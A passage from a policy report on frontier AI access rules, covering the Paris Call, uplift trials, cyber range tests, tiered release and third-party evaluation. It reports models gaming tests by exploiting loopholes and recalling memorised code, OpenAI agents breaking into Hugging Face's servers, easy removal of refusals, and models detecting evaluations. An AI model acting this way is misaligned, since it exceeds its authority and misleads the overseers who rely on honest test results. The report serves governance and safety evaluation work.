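CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that it has no penalties or binding deadlines and no international authority can order a company to suspend a model, so control stays with the developers for now.

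This criticism is largely right. In one respect the companies promised even less than in Seoul, where they had agreed not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Paris Call gives evaluators a result to publish but includes no agreed level at which that result must lead to restrictions.

Macron says binding rules will follow. "We are creating the beginning of a regulation of frontier AI," he told Les Echos, as quoted in French in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He wants to turn the work into European rules and press the United States, Canada and others to follow. At Bridgetown he went further and argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market.

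Losing market access would be a penalty, because developers want European customers. But France could hardly impose the condition alone. It shares a single market with the rest of the EU, where the AI Act already sets common rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, including duties to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Macron would need the agreement of the Commission and the other member states, which he had not announced.

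A condition that required only a signature would also achieve little. Governments would have to turn the principles into duties that an official can check, such as giving a named institute access before release or publishing results within a month, and be willing to exclude a company that refused. Google and Meta had not signed at the launch. Excluding their models would leave European users in much the same position as in June, this time because of a decision by their own governments.

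Even some friendly governments may prefer to share methods without adopting the same rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported sharing more about risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### A club that writes rules for others?

States outside these groups may see them as clubs whose members write the rules and expect everyone else to follow them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave them some reason to at Évian, where he told the G7 leaders that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", according to Japan Today. Most users of AI live outside the G7, and Altman did not explain which of them he counted as citizens of the free world.

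Supporters reply that the groups are open. The G7 invited Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea to some of the Évian discussions. Sierra Leone took part in the Paris meeting, and the Paris Call accepts new signatories. Libnanews reported that Britain wants to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. That would bring the smaller groups' work before a forum that includes China, India and Brazil.

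The OECD Principles are the best test of this reply, because they have had seven years to spread. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania adopted them at the start without being OECD members, and Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the organisation. Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine adopted them later. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text, with the support of China, India and Russia. The text therefore spread well beyond the rich democracies where it began. Adopting it did not force countries to choose sides either, since Brazil later helped found China's new AI organisation in Shanghai.

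But fewer than ten of the roughly 155 states outside the OECD had formally adopted the Principles by 2024. Those states accepted general aims that hardly anyone opposes and no one enforces. Adopting them does not show that these states would accept a foreign group's decision on which models are too dangerous to publish.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a useful comparison because it is binding. Japan and Canada, which are not members of the Council, signed it in February 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Signs 1st Int'l Treaty on AI*. Both had taken part in the negotiations as observers, which suggests that outsiders are more likely to accept a text if they can influence it while it is still a draft. But both are rich countries with experienced diplomats, and poorer states might need money and technical help to do the same.

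The stakes are higher for access than in either case. A country loses almost nothing by ignoring the OECD Principles, but one left out of a trusted-partner scheme could lose the best available tool for defending its banks and hospitals, while its attackers may have something similar. States could therefore be keen to join a group that offers access, and find exclusion much harder to accept. The members would need to publish their conditions for joining, judge every applicant by the same security standards, and help those that cannot yet meet them.

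## Whether the evidence can support common access rules

Governments that write common conditions for access, in a small group or at the UN, need to know how much harm and good each kind of access does. They now have some measurements of the risks, but far fewer of the benefits.

### What a rule has to compare

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a group gets a certain kind of access, minus the expected harm if it does not. Expected harm depends on how many people try to do something harmful, how often they succeed, and how much damage each success does.

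Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain attack, and 1% succeed with the tools they already have. If a new model raises the success rate to 1.4%, the marginal risk is 0.4 extra successful attacks a year. If the model also leads another 50 people to try, there will be 2.1 successful attacks instead of one, and the marginal risk rises to 1.1 a year. A researcher who measures only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

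Marginal benefit is the extra value that users get from the access, compared with the best alternative they already have.

Both quantities depend on the access style and the access group. Before a developer opens a chat service to the public, it should compare the service with the internet and the models people can already use. If it later considers publishing the same model's weights, it should compare them with the chat service, whose safeguards still work. Before giving a vetted hospital access to the full model, it should compare that model with the restricted public version. Evidence that the chat service is safe therefore does not show that publishing the weights would be safe.

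### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct measurement of marginal risk comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models helped beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

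The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant.

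The AI group did slightly better on other results. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered participants' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

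The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

It also provides little evidence about people with training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices gained so little from such knowledgeable models partly because beginners, unlike experts, often cannot ask precise questions or recognise a wrong answer. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences.

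The trial is also hard to apply to access rules because its comparison group had no AI, whereas a real attacker can already download older open-weight models. A new model would probably help that attacker less than it would help someone with only a search engine. But the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the trial. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 chat models did not make novices several times more successful, but it can't show that publishing the weights of a newer model would be safe.

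### Tests of cyberattacks

Cyber tests cover much newer models, but they measure what a model can do by itself, not how much it adds to what a human attacker could already do.

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish its weights. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, reached step 11.

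In another test, on 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target. The leading American models did so on about 20.

That simulated network had no defenders and contained a route planted for the attacker. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no planted route. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

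AISI cautioned that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was watching the network for intruders, and that one important Windows protection was off. It also said a configuration mistake had given the models an easier start than it intended. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

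Even so, these results justify more caution than the biology trial does. The AISI models received only a goal and worked out the attack themselves, so a person with the unprotected model might need little skill. In the biology trial, people still had to do the laboratory work, and most failed.

Test scores can also overstate ability. In tests by Irregular, an AI security testing company, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. But Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws in open-source code, and in roughly 80% of the successful runs that it reviewed, the model had drawn on code memorised in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. Evaluators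 therefore have to use unfamiliar code to test whether a model can find new flaws.

### Whether safeguards survive publication

According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned accounts that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, but a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer ban users. It has to rely on the refusals it trained into the model.

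The recent evidence suggests that these safeguards offer little protection:

- AISI's tests of two leading Chinese open-weight models met almost no resistance. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but usually helped when the testers simply asked again.
- SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.
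- Anthropic reported that it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model continued to do most normal tasks well, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and does not publish its own models' weights, so it has an interest in this finding, but SaferAI's result for the earlier model points the same way.

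Closed models also vary a great deal in how often they exploit loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. The security start-up Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but keeping a model closed doesn't make it behave well.

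Until more durable safeguards, such as filtered training data, hold up in independent tests, evaluators should assume that anyone who downloads a model can use all its abilities.

### How long a restriction lasts

Withholding a model's weights only delays the spread of its abilities. Researchers estimate the delay by finding how long ago a closed model first matched the score of today's best open model.

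Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the frontier on average since January. It had earlier put the gap at three months. For cyberattacks alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind. AISI's internal tests in 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. Two later estimates cover newer models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at GLM-5.3, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks at Kimi K3.1 Pro.

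| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The measured lag behind closed models depends on the test. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the long simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the main simulated attack than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been the best of its time.

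The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

An average lag doesn't predict when a particular ability will spread. AISI warned that it could not tell from its figures whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. There is some evidence that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, did. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks on browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The delay on that test was about four months.

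Researchers measured the lag while developers were free to publish. If all the leading developers agreed to withhold models with a certain ability, an open-weight equivalent would probably take longer to appear, so these figures do not show that a common rule would be pointless.

### What defenders could do with the head start

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models, but does not estimate how many weaknesses they could fix.

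Suppose approved defenders fix 10% of the remaining weaknesses each month, an assumed rate. After one month, 90% of the original weaknesses remain, and after two months, 81% (90% of 90%) remain. The share fixed after *n* months is therefore 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 34% after four months and 52% after seven.

| Assumed share of remaining weaknesses fixed each month | Fixed after 3 months | After 4 months | After 7 months |
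|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 27% | 34% | 52% |
| 20% | 49% | 59% | 79% |

At these rates, doubling the speed of repair achieves more than extending a four-month restriction to seven months. Governments should therefore consider how many defenders have access and whether they have the staff to install repairs, as well as how long the restriction lasts.

Several things would change the result:

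- **Coverage.** If the approved defenders look after only half of the affected systems, the 34% falls to 17%. Excluding foreign hospitals and utilities reduces coverage in this way.
- **New weaknesses.** If new software adds weaknesses each month equal to 5% of the original number, the total falls by only about 17% in four months.
- **Late access.** Defenders lose time if they have to wait for approval. A shutdown of 18 days, like the one in June 2026, uses up about a seventh of a four-month head start.
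- **Priorities.** If defenders fix the most dangerous weaknesses first, the risk falls faster than the number of weaknesses.

An attacker may also need only one weakness to get in. If a network has three such weaknesses and defenders fix each one independently at the 10% rate, the chance that they have fixed all three is about 4% after four months and 14% after seven. Spreading repairs over many networks would leave most networks open to attack, so a restricted release programme should help each organisation finish its repairs.

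The companies in Project Glasswing could replace the assumed 10% with a measured figure. They would have to report how many serious flaws the model found, how many they repaired each month, and how many users installed the repairs. They could publish these totals without identifying any unrepaired flaw.

### What researchers know about the benefits

The evidence on benefits is weaker. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models. It used related figures instead, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes worldwide in the long run, and a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before.

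These figures make a large benefit plausible but don't measure it. Open-source software is a different product, and the number of projects doesn't show what they achieved or whether a hosted model would have worked as well for them.

Cost is easier to measure, and AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of cyber tasks that both could always solve. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. The lower prices could help criminals as well as universities with small budgets. AISI used the prices of the developers' own hosted services, so the savings may be due as much to competition as to the publication of the weights.

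There is one good case of open-weight models helping defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work because it resembled an attack, so they used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote in July 2026 that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have, and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

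The Hugging Face case shows that open weights were more useful to a defender than an ordinary hosted account, but not that they were more useful than a hosted model without the cyber safeguards, which a vetted defender might have received. But an emergency is a bad time to apply for vetting, so governments that restrict open-weight models should offer defenders approval in advance.

Deeper access is also clearly useful for research. Some safety studies, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team, need the model's weights because the researchers examine what happens inside the model. A developer could measure the benefit by giving some randomly chosen research teams deeper access than others and comparing how many faults each group finds.

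A similar comparison would help show whether local languages are a reason to publish the newest weights. Researchers could adapt an open-weight model to Wolof, for example, and have Wolof speakers compare its health advice with that of the best hosted model. If the hosted model did as well, the language argument would be weaker, though a health ministry might still want a copy that no supplier could switch off.

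### The proposal for tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. The Centre for Future Generations proposal describes four possible outcomes:

- **Open download** would probably remain appropriate for most models.
- **Verified download** would let approved researchers have a copy of a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has a clear scientific benefit. The researchers would have to meet security standards, as users of sensitive medical databases do.
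- **A sandbox**, a controlled computing environment, would let researchers experiment with a model without receiving its weights.
- **No open release** might be the only safe choice for some future models.

The proposal calls for credible evidence that a developer can reduce the risks effectively. One suggested form is a safety case, in which the developer makes precise claims about a model, supports them with test results, and explains why the results justify the claims. The proposal identifies testing open-weight models against specific threats as the most urgent work.

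AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and infrastructure. Security agencies could contribute secret information. Developers would then apply the standards when they release a model. Formal international standards would be better still, according to the proposal, but AI is developing too quickly to wait for them.

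Verified downloads are the weakest part of the proposal because a single theft or leak of an approved researcher's copy could have the same effect as publishing the weights. A sandbox is safer for the most dangerous models, and verified downloads make more sense for models whose leak would be harmful but not disastrous.

The developer's role also needs limits. An institute should at least confirm which tier the evidence supports before the developer publishes any weights. Otherwise the tiers would add little to companies' existing safety frameworks.

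### Applying the tiers to one model

A hypothetical developer has built a model called Heron and wants to publish its weights. Heron is very good at several African languages. It succeeds in three of ten runs of a simulated network attack, while the best existing open-weight model succeeds in one of ten.

The evaluators first have to decide whether that difference is real. Ten runs each are not enough to tell, because if the two models were equally capable and succeeded four times in total, Heron would get at least three of the four successes by chance about 29% of the time. With 100 runs each, results of 30 and 10 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. AISI put the cost of a long run with GLM-5.2 at about $46, so 100 runs with a similar model would cost around $4,600, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Results from several different networks would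 be even more useful.

Suppose the larger test confirms the difference, and Heron still succeeds 30% of the time after the evaluators remove its refusals. Suppose also that the filters on its hosted service block nearly all attacks. The institute could then recommend these terms:

| Access group | Access to Heron | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Chat service with cyber safeguards | The filters work, and the developer can improve them |
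| Vetted defenders | Outputs without the cyber safeguards | They can use the time to repair their systems |
| Local language groups | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | They can adapt the model without receiving its weights |
| Safety researchers | Sandbox access to the model's internals | They can study it with little risk of a leak |
| Anyone | No weights for now, with a review after four months | Publication would spread an ability that existing open-weight models do not have |

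The institute should repeat the safety tests after the language groups have fine-tuned Heron, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when users don't intend it to.

Four months later, another company may have published a model that is just as good at breaking into networks. The marginal risk of publishing Heron would then be small, and continuing to withhold it would mainly harm the language groups. But if governments judged each release by its marginal risk, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. They could avoid this by applying the strictest test to the first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability. If a company ignored the rule, governments would at least know which release had changed the risk, though they could not undo the release.

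### Which rules the evidence supports now

The evidence is strong enough to support a common rule that an independent evaluator must test the most capable models, with their safeguards removed, before anyone publishes their weights. It is well established that people can remove a model's refusals, nobody can recall weights once they are published, and a set of tests costs little. Governments face a dilemma about whether to act before the evidence is complete, but in this case delaying a release unnecessarily by a few weeks does much less harm than wrongly allowing one.

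There is also a good case for giving vetted defenders in many countries early access to models with strong cyber abilities. Open-weight models have usually reached similar abilities within months, so slow approval takes away much of the defenders' head start. Any restriction on publishing such a model should be reviewed regularly, perhaps every four months, because its effect depends on which other models are available.

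The evidence supports neither a ban on all open-weight models nor a universal right to the weights of every frontier model. Most open-weight models are far less capable than the systems that broke into AISI's network, and a ban would remove benefits whose size is still uncertain. In biology, the results so far are too weak for negotiators to judge where to set an ability threshold.

A new biology trial would change this assessment most. It should use current models and compare three groups of novices: one with the internet alone, one with the internet and the best existing open-weight model, and one with a newer model without its safeguards. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

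If the newer model's group did much better than the group with the existing open-weight model, governments would have a strong reason to keep such weights private for much longer than a few months, because so short a delay helps little against a disease that has no vaccine. If a trial of that size found almost no difference, the risk of biological misuse by novices would be a much weaker reason not to publish the weights, and researchers would then need to test people with laboratory training.

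## Whether an agreement on access could be verified

Governments are unlikely to hold their own companies to a rule on testing or releasing models if they can't tell whether foreign companies obey it. How hard that is to check depends on what the parties promise.

| Promise | What an outsider would have to see | Who can see it today | How a breach would probably come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | The results, the access the testers had, and proof that the developer released the model they tested | The developer and the evaluators it invited | Users find a fault that a proper test would have caught, or an evaluator speaks out |
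| Admit only approved users | Customers' identities, the approval criteria and records of use | The developer and, in part, its cloud partners | Investigators trace an attack to an account, or an auditor checks a sample |
| Withhold weights | Where the copies are, and who has opened or moved them | The developer, until someone publishes them | The file appears online, or a rival's model turns out to be a copy |
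| Report incidents | Logs of what models did, including during training and testing | The developer, and sometimes the victim | A victim, whistleblower or court reveals an incident the company did not report |

Evaluators can confirm that they tested a model, but it is harder to prove that the developer then released the same one. Open weights are simple to check. The evaluator publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the model file. Any change to the file changes the code, so anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the code and compare. Customers of a hosted model cannot see the file, so they have to trust the developer or an inspector with access to its servers.

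An auditor could check a promise about approved users by sampling. Suppose a company has 2,000 approved accounts for a restricted model, and 20 belong to organisations that do not qualify. An auditor who examines 100 accounts at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of them. Examining 300 raises the chance to about 96%. The auditor would still miss a qualified customer that lets someone else use its account, unless the usage records show it.

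If a company publishes model weights it promised to withhold, the breach is immediately public. But if it secretly gives a copy to a foreign army, or a thief steals one, there may be no public sign for years.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how an unreported incident can surface. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Although this is an allegation and not a court's finding, it shows why governments need a second source of information, since a company that reports few incidents may have had few or may have left some unreported.

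### What evaluators need to see

Letting an evaluator check a model is itself an access decision. The Call for Control asks for "sufficient access" without defining it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models uses the same phrase. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), use three levels to describe what an evaluator gets:

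- **Black-box access:** the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, with only basic documentation.
- **Grey-box access:** the evaluator also sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and may be able to fine-tune it.
- **White-box access:** the evaluator can inspect the weights, the activity inside the model, the training data and the developer's own test results.

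If a model refuses every request to attack a power station, an evaluator with black-box access can record the refusals and try to get round them, but may not discover what the model could do if it complied. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can train it to stop refusing and then measure what it can do. With white-box access, the evaluator can also look for signs that the model detected the test and behaved differently because of it.

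Deeper access also makes a leak more damaging. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection.

### The RUSI framework

Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts, including engineers, evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. Many of the 39 took part in three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. The paper's views are the authors' own, but Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much outsiders may see.

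The framework covers only closed models, and only evaluators who work for companies or in independent research. It does not cover government regulators, so an international inspectorate could use its method but would have to assess its own risks.

The authors identify seven threats:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training method to build a similar model.
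- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for instance by planting hidden behaviour.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards with a jailbreak or similar method.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker obtains an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends.

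They add weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome. Their matrix rates how much each of eight types of access, from sending queries to entering the computing infrastructure, contributes to each of these eight threats. A rating is high if the access is a main means of carrying out the threat, medium if it helps substantially, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

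The row for queries looks like this, with some of the controls that the authors recommend for each threat:

| Threat from query access | Rating | How it could happen | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Many systematic queries provide data for an imitation | Limit queries and log sessions |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Probing shows what the model can do | Review patterns of queries |
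| Model manipulation | Not applicable | | |
| Safety bypass | High | Patterns of refusal reveal weak safeguards | Limit the testing period and agree how to disclose findings |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Someone spreads a jailbreak that works | Vet evaluators and set a deadline for telling the developer |
| Accidental exposure | Low | An evaluator reveals a weakness by mistake | Train staff and handle results securely |
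| Credential compromise | Medium | Someone leaks or shares a login | Require hardware security keys |
| Access persistence | Medium | The account stays open and information accumulates | Make logins expire automatically |

If a Kenyan institute had two weeks to query an unreleased model, the developer could set its login to expire when the two weeks ended and watch for bulk copying of answers. The high rating for safety bypass would be a poor reason to refuse the institute, because looking for jailbreaks is part of its job. The developer should instead control who learns about a jailbreak before it is fixed.

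The paper treats write access, which lets an evaluator change the model's internals, as the riskiest type overall. But it rates the risk of theft as high for read access and medium for write access, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them exactly. An agreement that let inspectors look at weights but not change them would therefore still need strong protection against theft.

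These ratings come from expert judgement, published research and known incidents, not from measured rates of theft or leaks. The paper describes them as indicative and asks for evaluators and developers to collect data that could correct them.

### Government tests and the EU's powers

Governments have tested unreleased models for several years, with developers' consent. The US testing framework is voluntary. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says that the US and UK institutes and several private laboratories received early and launch-ready versions of its o3 model. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The wider international network of institutes ran its joint exercises on models that anyone could download, so those exercises are less informative about how to check a secret one.

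Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without the developer's consent, mainly through Articles 91 to 93. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

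This is much closer to an inspection power than anything the summits produced. But it applies only to models on the European market, and the Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Countries outside the EU have no right to what the Commission learns. They benefit if a developer fixes a fault everywhere, but they can't ask the Commission to check a model for them.

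### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before launch could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies.

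In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if a finding would help an attacker, but it needs a fixed limit so that the company can't postpone bad news indefinitely.

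On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-level access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms for METR at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) give those for Apollo at OpenAI.

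| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Material | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams see them | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Access only within an agreed scope |
| Staff | Free to share information as with a colleague, within those limits | Approved staff; before a substantive talk with others, Apollo must involve OpenAI |
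| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR may be able to check how Anthropic tests its models and handles incidents, but because of the ban on customer data, it probably can't check whether every customer of a restricted model qualifies for it. An agreement on approved users would need a separate auditor with access to customer records, perhaps one that sees who the customers are but not what they ask the model.

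OpenAI's other assessors have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing internal tests of whether models behave as intended, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

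Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI dismissed. Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not approved.

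Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since employees don't normally need the company's permission to talk to one another. Still, one of Apollo's terms could be useful in an international agreement. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An inspectorate could use the same rule to show other governments the limits of its findings without revealing secrets.

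Independence is a problem at both companies, because each chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But those examiners work for the regulator, and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic also says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. Yet it will pay another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A government could reduce such conflicts by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on developers.

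### Published weights, internal use and state secrets

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own open models. An order from the Commission to withdraw a model from the market would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. Verification of open-weight models therefore has to be complete before publication. A workable rule would require the developer to give notice, wait for an evaluator to test the model, and publish only the file whose hash the evaluator has recorded.

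Internal use is harder to check because nothing has to leave the company. From outside, a data centre that runs an unreleased model for the developer's own staff may look the same as one that serves customers. Embedded evaluators can look inside, but they need enough time. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and one researcher described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident. Inspectors could miss a lot if an agreement gave them only a few days on site.

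States will guard their secrets even more closely than companies do. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory could check a promise about testing but might also learn how to build the model, and an American inspector in China would pose the same risk. Governments may also refuse to discuss military uses or what their intelligence services know. They could more easily agree to inspectors from a third country who reported only whether a model passed an agreed test. That would reveal less, but a government would have to accept the result without seeing all the evidence.

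### Which methods exist and which are only designs

| Method | What it could help verify | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of unreleased models | Testing before release | In use, with developers' consent |
| Commission evaluations | Developers' duties under EU law | Legal powers in force since August |
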